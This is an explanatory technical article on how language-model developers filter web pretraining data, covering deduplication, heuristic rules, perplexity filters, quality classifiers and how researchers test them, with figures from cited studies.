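# Model-based filtering of pretraining data: how perplexity, classifier and influence scores choose documents, and what models learn as a result

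## From web crawl to training set, and where a scorer acts

Model-based filtering of pretraining data means using one machine-learning model to choose the text that another will train on. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, collect far more web text than they use, because much of it is advertising, menus, spam or copies of other pages. They used to sort it mostly with hand-written rules. Now they leave much of the sorting to scorers, which are models that give each document a number. That number determines whether the document is removed, kept or repeated in the training set.

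### Pretraining and how developers measure it

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model. Software splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is about 0.7 if the probability was one half and about 6.9 if it was one in a thousand. Training adjusts the numbers that make up the model, called its parameters, to reduce the average loss.

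Validation loss is the same average on text held out of training. It registers small improvements that test scores miss, but it depends on the choice of held-out text. For example, a set heavy in encyclopedia articles favours models trained on such articles. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, come closer to measuring what users want from a model. Two that appear throughout the research on filtering are MMLU and HellaSwag. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from school mathematics to professional law. In HellaSwag, the model must pick the most likely ending for short everyday passages. A score on either benchmark is much less informative if the questions have leaked into the training data, which researchers call contamination.

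Training also requires computation, or compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The usual estimate is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a public testbed for comparing training sets, uses this formula to estimate that training a model of 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens takes 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs. That is about 3,700 hours on a single H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips.

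### Extraction, deduplication and rules

Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages maintained by a non-profit foundation. The archive grows every month, and the August 2026 crawl alone holds 2.14 billion pages. Reflection, an American AI company, combined a selected part of this archive with pages from other providers to train Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Reflection started with 245 billion raw pages and gives unusually full counts of what happened to them.

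A raw page is HTML, the markup that tells a browser what to display, and its useful text is mixed with menus, cookie notices and scripts. An extractor pulls that text out. The archive provides a plain-text version of every page, but Li and colleagues trained better models on text extracted from the HTML. With either of two dedicated extractors, the average score on 22 benchmark tasks was at least 2.5 points higher than with the archive's text. The choice of extractor also matters, because each follows its own rules about page layout. *ReScraper* (2026) cites a finding that pooling the output of several extractors recovers far more usable text than the best single one. Reflection wrote its own extractor because open-source parsers often mangle or drop mathematics and code. Later stages cannot repair this loss, so if the extractor drops the equations from a physics page, the scorer rates the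 page without them.

Language identification comes next in many pipelines. A small classifier estimates the probability that a page is in English, and the developer sets a cut-off. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.65, and *CuraWeb* (2026) uses 0.5.

Deduplication removes far more. Exact deduplication computes a short fingerprint of each text and keeps one page per fingerprint. This reduced Beam's 245 billion pages to 97 billion. *CuraWeb*, built from twelve years of successive crawls, shrank by a larger proportion at this step, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, probably because the crawls revisit many of the same pages.

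Near-copies, such as one press release under two different site headers, need a fuzzier method called MinHash. The version Penedo and colleagues used lists every run of five consecutive words in a document and compresses the list into 112 numbers. These are chosen so that any one number matches between two documents with probability *s*, the share of runs they have in common. The software then groups the numbers into 14 buckets of eight and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one bucket. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or about 5% for documents that share half their runs, 77% for three quarters, and over 99% for nine tenths.

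Removing duplicates can lower the average quality of a dataset. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated 96 crawls against one another, working from the newest to the oldest, which left about a tenth of the text in a crawl from 2013. They trained one model on that remainder and another on the text the procedure had removed (after removing duplicates within it), and the model trained on the removed text was better. Pages worth keeping online tend to reappear in later crawls, so the procedure removed them from the 2013 crawl, and what remained contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. The team settled on deduplicating each crawl separately. The Allen Institute for AI instead removed duplicates aggressively in *Olmo 3* (2025) and later repeated the documents that scored well.

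Heuristic filters use hand-written rules instead of a learned model. Penedo and colleagues tested 16 candidate rules and kept three, which drop documents where few lines end in punctuation, where many characters sit in duplicated lines, or where most lines are very short. Together the three removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about one point.

Rules of this sort suit ordinary prose, but a page of code or equations breaks most of them. Reflection found that a widely used set of such rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the technical web text it had chosen for Beam, or some 1.8 trillion tokens. So it first sorted pages into mathematics, code, other science and technology (STEM), and general English, and looked for separate rules for each group. To compare candidate rules, it had a large language model rate a sample of pages from 0 to 4, then divided the rise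 in average rating from each rule by the fraction of tokens the rule removed. A rule that deletes at random scores zero on this measure. Beam's "hand-written" filters therefore already reflect a model's judgement of what good text is.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts the web text left after each stage, in trillions of tokens and without non-English pages, which went through a separate pipeline:

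| Web domain | Sorted by domain | After fuzzy deduplication | After heuristic filters | After classifiers | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 35% |
| Code | 2.42 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 19% |
| STEM | 6.91 | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 33% |
| General English | 100.8 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 6.7 | 7% |
| Total | 111.0 | 52.7 | 19.5 | 9.7 | 9% |

Fuzzy deduplication removes 58 trillion of the 101 trillion tokens lost between the first column and the last, rules remove 33 trillion, and quality classifiers remove just under 10 trillion, which is half of the text that reaches them. The classifiers run after all the tests that need less compute, when most of the obvious junk is gone and the choice is often between one readable page and another.

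The order of stages is an engineering choice, and it affects the percentage of documents each stage removes. *Olmo 3* first applied its rules and language filter, which cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, and then deduplicated, which left 9.7 billion. A figure such as "the filter removed half" therefore means little unless the reader knows which stages ran before the filter.

### What the scorer does

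*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) divides every selection method into two parts. A utility function maps each document to a number, and a selection mechanism uses that number to decide how many copies of the document to include, if any. It helps to consider the two separately because a poor ranking or a badly placed cut-off can produce a poor training set even if the other is sound.

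The simplest mechanism is a threshold. If a developer has a pool of one trillion tokens and wants a training set of 250 billion, a threshold takes the best-scoring quarter once. A repeat schedule instead takes several copies of the best text and fills the rest of the set with single copies of the next best. The Allen Institute got better results from the schedule when good data was scarce. One of the curves in *Olmo 3* drops the bottom 40% of documents and repeats the top 5% seven times. Reflection adopted the same framework for Beam, with twenty quality tiers and a lower cap of about two repeats. Across its web and other sources, Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens came from 13.7 trillion distinct ones, an average of 1.73 epochs, or passes over the data.

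A scorer can judge parts of a document instead of the whole. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one model deletes noisy lines within a page and another rates each page on eight measures, including factual accuracy and information density.

Three kinds of scorer dominate the research, and each answers a different question about a text.

- A perplexity filter runs an existing language model over the document and measures how well that model predicts it: is the text predictable?
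- A quality classifier is a small model that learns from examples of good text, or from the ratings of a larger language model, and scores everything else accordingly: does the text look like good text, or would it get a good rating?
- An influence method estimates how adding or removing the document would change the trained model's performance: does the text help?

Only influence scores are defined in terms of the model that the developer is trying to build. Perplexity and classifier scores are proxies for influence, and developers still use them largely because they take less compute.

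A scorer must process all the text, including what it will reject, so the compute it uses per token matters. Running a model with *N* parameters over a token takes about 2*N* operations, roughly a third of the 6*N* needed to train on it. In the 138-billion-token setting of Li and colleagues, the pool holds 7.85 trillion tokens, so scoring all of it with a model as large as the one being trained would take about 19 times the compute of the training run. Even a small scorer needs substantial compute at web scale. Penedo and colleagues used 6,000 H100 hours to apply a compact classifier to 15 trillion tokens, more than the 3,700 hours of the training run above.

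This is why the scorer usually comes late, after stages that need little compute have shrunk the pool, and why so many pipelines rely on fastText, a classifier that averages learned vectors for words and short phrases and applies one linear formula to the result. The Allen Institute had larger neural models that could label pages by topic, but trained a fastText model to imitate them because it runs faster. As training runs grow, scoring can take up a smaller share of the total compute. Training Beam took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the 6*ND* estimate, and running a one-billion-parameter scorer over the 19.5 trillion tokens that survived its filtering rules would have added about 1%.

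### How researchers test a filter

Comparing two finished models trained on different data shows little about which data is better. Li and colleagues point out that such models usually also differ in architecture, compute or training settings, any of which could explain the better score. In a controlled experiment, the researcher holds these fixed, applies two filters to the same pool, trains a model on the same number of tokens from each selection, and compares validation loss and benchmark scores.

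For most of their tests, Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens. They trained two models on each version of the data, with different random samples and starting values, and averaged the scores. They chose benchmarks on which scores varied little between runs, rose steadily during training and were above chance at this small model size. Contamination needs separate attention, because a filter that happens to favour pages with test questions would appear to work very well. Reflection removes any training document that contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in a test item.

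Small tests that fix the number of tokens can make strict filters look better than they would at full scale. A short run on 28 billion tokens never exhausts a large pool, however strict the filter, but a full-scale run on the same selection may have to repeat its documents many times. Reflection addressed this by shrinking the supply of data in proportion to the length of the run, so that a small model repeated each source about as often as Beam would.

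Reflection also expresses differences in loss as differences in compute. It trains baseline models of increasing size and fits a curve, *L*(*C*) = *aCᵇ* + *c*, that predicts the loss from compute *C*. If a model trained on a new selection of data reaches some loss with compute *C*, the curve shows how much compute the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss. The compute efficiency is the baseline's compute divided by *C*, so a value of 1.10 means that the baseline would have needed 10% more. The *Beam Model Technical Report* treats changes of 5% or less as noise.

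Noise is a serious problem at these sizes. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes and with three random seeds. At one billion parameters, the standard deviation in accuracy between runs that differed only in their seed was as high as two percentage points, which is more than the gains reported for many filters. In the same experiments, the ranking of datasets at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better at one billion about 80% of the time. Li and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 between scores at smaller scales and scores at seven billion parameters.

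Comparing datasets under identical training settings may itself be misleading. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on the dataset from *DataComp-LM* and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original gave better results at one learning rate (the size of each training step), and the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. They explain the reversal by approximating how a single training step changes validation loss. To first order, the step lowers the loss in proportion to the learning rate and to how well the training text's gradient, the direction in which it pushes the parameters, aligns with that of the validation text. A second term, which depends on the curvature of the loss, grows with the square of the learning rate and can reverse the datasets' ranking. A full-scale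 developer would tune the settings for each dataset, since the best settings differ between datasets.

Their remedy is to run small tests at a very low learning rate, where the first term dominates. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between the small model and a tuned one-billion-parameter model above 0.95. Their results agree only partly with those of Li and colleagues, who had reported that gains from better data were largely independent of training settings. A reversal between two versions of one dataset is easier to reconcile with that finding, because the versions are similar, but at a standard learning rate Wang and colleagues saw large reorderings across all 23 datasets. Their small model had less than a third of the parameters of the smallest in *DataComp-LM*, which may explain some of the disagreement. A narrow win for one filter over another, in one small model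 at one learning rate, is weak evidence that the filter is better.

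## Perplexity as a measure of a document

A perplexity filter ranks documents by their average loss per token under an existing model, called the reference model. The perplexity of a document of *N* tokens is the exponential of that average:

PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁ … *xᵢ*₋₁)),

where *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁ … *xᵢ*₋₁) is the probability of token *xᵢ* given the tokens before it. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. The losses are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 1.61, their average is 1.50, and the exponential of 1.50 is about 4.5. The model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four or five equally likely tokens. The minimum is 1, for a text that the model predicts with certainty. One surprising token matters a great deal in a short text: if the third probability were 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the perplexity would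 be 25. In a text of a thousand tokens, the same surprise would hardly register.

Perplexity is much older than the filtering of web text. Jing and Xu (2019), in *A Survey on Neural Network Language Models*, trace it to 1977 work by Jelinek and colleagues and describe its usual purpose as comparing models on the same text, where lower perplexity is better. Filtering instead uses one model to compare different texts, and it is not obvious whether texts with lower or higher perplexity are better.

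The link between prediction and compression helps to explain why. A compressor built on the reference model needs about log₂(1/*p*) bits to store a token of probability *p*, so the four-token text above takes 8.6 bits. Kim and Baek (2024) argue from this in *Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models* that low-perplexity text carries little information and should be removed first. But random characters are the hardest text to compress, and a model learns nothing useful from them, so text at either end of the perplexity scale can be worthless for training.

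### A score for a pair

A document's perplexity depends on both its text and the reference model. A page of case law may have high perplexity under a model trained on news and low perplexity under one trained on court records. *SynthCoder* (2025), which describes the training of a code-completion model, filters the corpus separately for each family of models because the same sample scores differently under each.

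Models also split the same text into different tokens, so their perplexities per token are not directly comparable. To compare models, researchers often use bits per byte, which divides the total number of bits by the length of the text in bytes. If the four tokens above took up 20 bytes, the result would be 0.43 bits per byte.

The reference model's training data can change what perplexity measures. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) distinguish two cases. If the reference model was trained on a curated collection such as Wikipedia, perplexity measures how far a document is from that collection. If it was trained on a random sample of the pool it will score, perplexity is closer to a measure of difficulty.

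### Keeping low, middle or high perplexity

Given a ranking by perplexity and a retained fraction of, say, one half, a developer can keep three different parts of the pool:

- **Low:** keep the half with the lowest perplexity. This removes garbled text and lists of unrelated keywords, along with unusual but valid writing.
- **Middle:** keep everything between the 25th and 75th percentiles. This removes a quarter at each end.
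- **High:** keep the half with the highest perplexity. This removes templates, repetition and other easily predicted text, and it retains whatever gibberish is in the pool.

Web-scale filtering first favoured documents with low perplexity. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) built *CCNet*, a Facebook pipeline that turns Common Crawl into text collections by language. They trained a reference model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. These were 5-gram models, which estimate the probability of a token from how often it followed the previous four in the training text. Such models are crude predictors but run quickly on ordinary processors, and scoring took 13% of the time in the main processing stage. The pipeline then divided the documents in each language into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail, in order of rising perplexity. Each language had its own cut-offs because the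 amount of Wikipedia training text varied widely. The English model had over 40 times as much as the Gujarati one.

To test the ranking, Wenzek and colleagues trained English word vectors (lists of numbers that represent word meanings) on each third. On an analogy test, the vectors from the head scored 77.9%, those from the middle 74.2% and those from the tail 62.0%. The order was the same in Polish. The team also trained BERT, an early language model, on text from the head, and it did better than a version trained on Wikipedia itself. That comparison shows the value of more varied text, but not whether the head was better than the other thirds for training BERT.

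Wenzek and colleagues found keyword lists in the high-perplexity tail, as intended, but also blog comments in a spoken style and specialist forums full of jargon. The comments and forums were there because their vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's. The team therefore did not delete anything by score and left that decision to users.

Four years later, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared all three rules in *When Less is More*. They started with 7.6 billion tokens from one crawl, already cleaned by rule-based filters, and kept 10, 30, 50 or 70% of it. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on each selection for 33 billion tokens, enough to repeat even the full pool more than four times. The reference models ranged from 124 million to 52 billion parameters.

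They also tried two more elaborate scores. EL2N, borrowed from image research, measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from an ideal prediction, which would put all the probability on the actual next token, and averages this error over the text. For the memorization score, they gave the model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted how many of the next 32 it reproduced exactly.

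Perplexity did better than EL2N and memorization, which did about as well as random selection. Training on only the middle half of the data, as ranked by the 52-billion-parameter model, lowered perplexity on held-out text by 0.97% compared with training on everything, and training on the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. Of the low, middle and high perplexity selections, the low ones did worst, and they did even worse when the reference model was larger.

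These gains are small. When Marion and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, a random subset also beat the full dataset in some cases. Random deletion should not improve a dataset, so part of the measured advantage may be due to chance. But the middle selections beat random ones at every retained fraction and at both model sizes, which is stronger evidence that the ranking is useful.

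A 52-billion-parameter scorer takes too much compute for most purposes. Ankner and colleagues tested whether a small one would work. They trained a 125-million-parameter reference model on 26 billion tokens from the pool, then used it to select data for models with one and three billion parameters. They judged the results by 33 question-answering tasks instead of held-out perplexity, and repeated every experiment on two pools, the Pile and Dolma. The Pile combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, legal opinions and code, and only 16% of it is general web pages, while 81% of Dolma is web pages from Common Crawl.

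With one billion parameters and half the data retained, the average scores were as follows, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Text kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Lowest-perplexity half | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Highest-perplexity half | 15.62 | 14.52 |

In models with three billion parameters, the best rule for each pool still raised scores, by 2.04 points on the Pile and 0.59 on Dolma. The filtered models also reached the unfiltered models' final score in 1.45 and 1.14 times fewer steps, respectively. Which part of the ranking was kept mattered more than how much. Keeping 25, 50 or 75% by the best rule always beat no filtering, whereas the wrong rule could do worse than no filtering. A small reference model is therefore useful, though Marion and colleagues got better rankings from larger ones.

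### Why the best rule differs

Wenzek and colleagues found low perplexity best, Marion and colleagues found middle perplexity best, and Ankner and colleagues found middle or high perplexity best, depending on the pool. The experiments differed in at least four ways, so these results contradict each other less than they appear to.

Whether it is better to remove high-perplexity or low-perplexity text depends partly on how clean the pool is. CCNet scored text that had gone through deduplication and language identification but no quality rules, so much of its high-perplexity text was junk. Once quality rules have removed most of the junk, the remaining high-perplexity text is more likely to be unusual than broken, and it becomes better to remove low-perplexity text, which includes templates and near-repetitions.

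The reference set is another possible explanation, since CCNet's models were trained on Wikipedia, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Marion and colleagues also tried a reference model trained on Wikipedia, and its best selection still came from the middle of the perplexity range. That selection did 0.69% better than the best one made with a similar model trained on Common Crawl.

The mix of sources probably accounts for much of the difference between the Pile and Dolma. Code and scientific papers follow strict conventions, and the reference model predicted them easily. Keeping the high-perplexity end of the Pile therefore selected partly by topic. It nearly doubled the share of general web text and cut the shares of GitHub code, arXiv papers and biomedical articles to a third or less. Most of the test questions concerned general knowledge, common sense and language, for which web text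 is good training data. On tasks with symbols, such as arithmetic and logic, the three-billion-parameter model's score fell from 4.88 to 2.91. Dolma was already mostly web text, so changing the mix could help less, and both ends of the ranking were worth trimming. This explanation fits the results, but Ankner and colleagues offer no theory that would predict the best rule for a new pool.

Finally, the studies measured success differently. Marion and colleagues used perplexity on held-out text from the same crawl. This measure favours selections that resemble the crawl as a whole, which by itself gives documents of middling perplexity an advantage. On the Pile, the filtered one-billion-parameter model had a worse held-out perplexity than the unfiltered one, 8.51 against 7.83, even though it answered more questions correctly. The same happened on Dolma. Tuning a filter to held-out perplexity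 may therefore rule out a selection that would have produced a better model.

### Hard cases

A developer can use the formula to work out how perplexity treats the kinds of text they care about, and in several cases can compare the result with measurements.

Boilerplate such as a cookie notice appears on millions of pages in nearly the same words. A reference model trained on web text will predict the notice easily and give it a low perplexity. A model trained on Wikipedia, which contains few such notices, may give it a high one. A filter that keeps low-perplexity documents would therefore keep the notice if it used the web model, but could remove it if it used the Wikipedia model.

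Markup can also lower a page's perplexity. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studies crawler tarpits, websites that trap web crawlers in machine-generated pages. Much of their text is nonsense from a Markov generator, a simple program that picks each word based on the few before it, but the pages still get low perplexities because their HTML tags are so predictable. Removing the tags roughly doubles the median perplexity of every tarpit collection tested and takes it past the filter's cut-off. Another anti-AI source, Poison Fountain, serves plain text that has lower perplexity under two language models than FineWeb, the filtered web dataset of Penedo and colleagues. A filter that removes only high-perplexity text would let most of it through.

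Repetition can lower a page's perplexity under a modern language model, because the model can copy from earlier text. Suppose a page repeats the same 50-token sentence 20 times, and the average loss per token is 4 on the first copy and 0.1 on the rest. The average over the page is about 0.3, which gives a perplexity of 1.3, whereas a single copy would have scored 55. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a 41-billion-token collection of European Portuguese, reports that among the documents its rules removed, the repetitive ones had lower perplexity than the others under language models of seven to nine billion parameters. A 5-gram model predicts each token from only the previous four, so repeating the sentence barely changes the page's perplexity.

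If every cell of a table holds one random digit, even a perfect model can only give each digit a probability of 0.1, which is a perplexity of 10. If a separator is added after each digit, the model will soon predict the separators with near certainty. The average loss per token then halves, and the perplexity drops to about 3.2. The formatting changes the table's place in the ranking, although the table contains the same information.

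An obscure poem is likely to have high perplexity, perhaps close to that of a page of garbled text, because its unusual word order and imagery make each token harder to predict. A famous poem may have very low perplexity because the reference model has seen it many times and partly memorized it, so perplexity is a poor measure of how well either poem is written.

A newly coined scientific term has a high loss when it first appears, but one term has little effect on a page's perplexity. If a 200-token abstract has a perplexity of 12 without the term, adding three tokens with a combined loss of 20 nats raises it only to about 13. A page with many unfamiliar names is more likely to have a high perplexity, like the specialist forums in CCNet's tail.

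Like spoken-style comments, a page in dialect is likely to have high perplexity because its spellings and phrases are rare in most reference sets.

In most of these cases the score accurately measures how predictable a document is. But a document can be predictable for several reasons, and only some of them relate to whether it is worth training on.

### Word frequencies as a supplement or a substitute

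Kim and Baek tried to protect technical vocabulary by adding a measure of word rarity to each document's average loss. The measure reflects how rare each word is in the whole corpus, regardless of context. They removed the documents with the lowest totals, so between two equally predictable documents, their method keeps the one with rarer words.

One experiment trained a 125-million-parameter model on about three billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web dataset, and measured its perplexity on news text, where lower is better. Perplexity was 90.2 without filtering, 84.1 when the combined score was used to remove half the documents, and 91.1 when perplexity alone was used. On Wikipedia articles, the combined score again did better than perplexity alone, but removing half the data by either score made the model worse than not filtering. The test is small and relies entirely on the assumption that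 the lowest-ranked documents can be discarded.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, went further and dropped the reference model. Their starting point is that ordinary prose mixes common grammatical words, such as "the" and "is", with rarer words that carry the content, in fairly steady proportions. The method counts how often each token occurs in the corpus and converts the counts into probabilities, called priors. For every document it calculates two numbers:

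- the mean of the logarithms of the priors, which is extreme if the document consists mostly of line breaks or of foreign characters;
- the standard deviation of the priors, which tends to be unusual in a list of nouns with no grammatical words.

It then discards the documents furthest from the median on either number. This is a version of the middle rule with a much simpler measure of predictability.

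Seo and colleagues used it to keep half of a six-billion-token sample of Dolma and trained models of two sizes on the result. Average scores over 20 benchmarks, again with 0 for guessing, were:

| Filter | Time to filter | 137 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.96 | 5.78 |
| fastText classifier | 3.6 hours | 5.39 | 7.09 |
| Perplexity, middle half | 216 GPU hours | 5.26 | 8.22 |
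| Token priors | 0.25 hours | 6.65 | 9.20 |

The time saved depends on whether a developer has to train the reference model, which took 160 of the 216 GPU hours. With a downloaded model, scoring would still take 56 GPU hours, against a quarter of an hour for the priors. The quarter of an hour is for priors estimated from a tenth of the corpus, but priors estimated from only 1% picked out nearly the same outliers.

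The gain in quality is less certain. At 1.5 billion parameters, perplexity filtering scored slightly higher than the priors on world knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The priors did better only on language understanding and symbolic tasks. On symbolic tasks, perplexity filtering cut the score from 13.2 to 7.9, while the priors cut it to 11.1. The priors' overall lead of one point is smaller than the largest differences Magnusson and colleagues saw between runs with different random seeds. However, Seo and colleagues found the same ranking with a three-billion-parameter model and twice the training.

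Token priors handle some hard cases surprisingly well. When the researchers inserted made-up technical terms into typical 512-token passages, 98% of the passages stayed within the middle half of the ranking after seven insertions, and 67% after nine. For comparison, Wikipedia articles use their own title only about once per passage of that length. Token priors handle minority languages less well. Almost all Chinese text was an outlier when there was 1% as much of it as the surrounding English text, but it was no more likely than chance to be removed once it passed 20%. Seo and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a model cannot learn a language from a few pages, but it also means that the filter keeps a language only if it is already common in the data.

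The method ignores word order, so shuffling all the tokens in a document leaves both numbers the same. It finds text with a strange vocabulary but misses fluent nonsense that uses words in ordinary proportions. Detecting that still requires a model that takes word order into account.

### Comparing the losses of many models

All the filters so far assume that some level of predictability is best. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids that assumption by comparing models. If the models that predict a website well also tend to do well on a benchmark, training on that website may improve performance on the benchmark. If not, the site is probably less useful, however easy or hard it is to predict.

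They took 90 public models and measured the loss of each, in bits per byte, on 9,841 web domains. Let *xₖⱼ* be the loss of model *k* on domain *j*, and *yₖ* its error rate on the benchmark. The score of the domain is

*γⱼ* = Σ sign(*yₖ* − *yₗ*) × (rankⱼ(*xₖⱼ*) − rankⱼ(*xₗⱼ*)),

summed over all pairs of models *k* and *l*. A pair adds to the score if the model with more benchmark errors also has the higher loss on the domain, and subtracts from it if the order is reversed. Using ranks instead of the losses themselves keeps a few extreme values from dominating. The selection takes every page once from the highest-scoring domain, then from the next, until it has enough tokens. A fastText classifier trained to separate chosen domains from the rest can then score individual pages.

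The justification assumes that benchmark error rises with a weighted sum of the losses on all domains. If so, and if no weight is negative, training on domains in proportion to their weights minimises the expected error. However, the data are observational, and a good model may predict a domain well because it is larger or better trained in general. The correlation alone cannot show that adding more text from that domain would improve a model, so training runs are needed to check.

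In the first such test, with 160-million-parameter models and eight benchmarks, the method had an average rank of 1.75 (lower is better). Random selection averaged 3.75, as did the best classifier from *DataComp-LM* with its usual English-only filter. That filter put the classifier at a disadvantage because four of the benchmarks were in other languages. When the researchers chose the right language for it by hand, its average rank was 1.375, better than the method's.

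Thrush and colleagues' second round of experiments is more informative because they registered it in advance. They used 22 benchmarks and models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their method beat the classifier on a raw pool, and its advantage grew with model size, but it brought no benefit on a pool that had already been extensively filtered. This was predictable from the correlations. In the filtered pool almost all of them were between 0.29 and 0.33, which gave little basis for choosing one domain over another, whereas in the raw pool they ranged from −0.07 to 0.32.

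### Perplexity in recent pipelines

Developers still use perplexity, but often for a narrower job than ranking the whole pool. *Decouple Searching from Training* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for a 22-trillion-token corpus in which perplexity filtering is one of several cleaning steps, alongside deduplication and a fastText filter. *SynthCoder* drops the 5% of code samples with the lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest, far less than the 50% cut that worked best in most of the experiments above.

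Some developers set an absolute limit instead of a percentile. *LegalOne* (2026), which presents a family of models for Chinese law, reports removing every text with a perplexity above 30 under Qwen3-4B, a public model with four billion parameters. The remaining 100 billion tokens or so went into mid-training, a later stage that adapts a pretrained model to a field. A fixed number is convenient for combining sources, but a developer who switched to another reference model would have to find a new limit.

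Perplexity is also used to check other filters. *Fine PT-PT Web* scores samples of what each rule removed and compares them with the text that survived. Such a comparison can mislead because repetitive pages can score well, which would suggest that the rule against repetition was discarding the best text in the pool.

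## Classifiers trained on examples of good text

To filter with a quality classifier, a developer needs a small collection of text that looks good, called the reference set, whereas filtering by perplexity requires a language model.

### The method step by step

The procedure has changed little since 2020. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe it in roughly these steps:

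1. Choose a reference set. Anything from a few thousand to a few million documents will do. These are the positive examples.
2. Draw an equally large random sample from the web pool. These are the negative examples.
3. Convert each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Nait Saada and colleagues use a model called SBERT, which produces 384 numbers. Many developers use fastText instead.
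4. Train a binary classifier on the embeddings. In the simplest case, logistic regression, the score is *s* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*w*·*v* + *b*))), where *v* is the embedding and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Scores run from 0 to 1.
5. Score a sample of the pool and find the cut-off that leaves the desired retained fraction, such as the top 10%.
6. Score the whole pool and keep every document above the cut-off.

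No one rates the documents. The labels record only where each text came from, so an excellent web page in the random sample counts as a negative example and a dull page in the reference set counts as a positive one. A classifier can therefore be very accurate at this task without measuring quality. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes a rebuilt version of GPT-3's filter that separated reference text from web text with 91.7% accuracy, which shows only that the two differ in wording.

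### GPT-3 and the random threshold

The method's best-known early use was to filter training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI trained a logistic regression classifier on word counts. The positive examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books from the web, and WebText, a set of pages gathered by following links. The negative examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages.

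OpenAI selected documents at random, favouring those with higher scores, instead of using a fixed cut-off, so that it would retain some text unlike the reference set. For each document, its software drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small values and occasionally a large one, and kept the document if the number exceeded 1 − *s*, where *s* is the document's score. With the setting OpenAI chose, α = 9, the probability of keeping a document is (2 − *s*)⁻⁹. This is 100% for a score of 1, 42% for 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5, and about 1 in 500 for 0. OpenAI chose α so that the selection matched the distribution of scores on WebText, and it judged the result by loss on other kinds of text rather than by benchmarks.

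Lower values of α keep many more documents. *The Pile* (2021) reports that a similar classifier kept 6% of Common Crawl documents at α = 9 and 24% at α = 3, the value chosen for that dataset. At α = 3, even a document with a score of 0 has a one-in-eight chance of being kept, so many of the documents kept may have low scores. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) describes tests of several settings with 1.3-billion-parameter models.

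GPT-3's filter reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. OpenAI still trusted this text less than its curated sources. The training run covered less than half of the filtered crawl but went through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

### DataComp-LM and the choice of reference set

Four years later, Li and colleagues tested the method against its rivals for *DataComp-LM*. They started from a web pool that had already been through rules and deduplication, applied one filter at a time, and trained models with about one billion parameters. These were the average scores on their 22 core benchmark tasks:

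| Filter | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Top fifth of sites by PageRank, a measure of how central a site is in the web's links | 26.1 |
| Removal of documents with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Linear classifier on BGE, a pretrained embedding | 27.2 |
| AskLLM, which prompts a language model to judge each document | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity | 29.0 |
| Top-*k* average logits, a measure related to perplexity | 29.2 |
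| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The fastText classifier beat the two filters based on predictability by about one point, which is within the noise that Magnusson and colleagues found at this size. Its lead over no filtering is more convincing. The same method failed with the BGE classifier, which used a more sophisticated embedding but scored slightly below no filtering.

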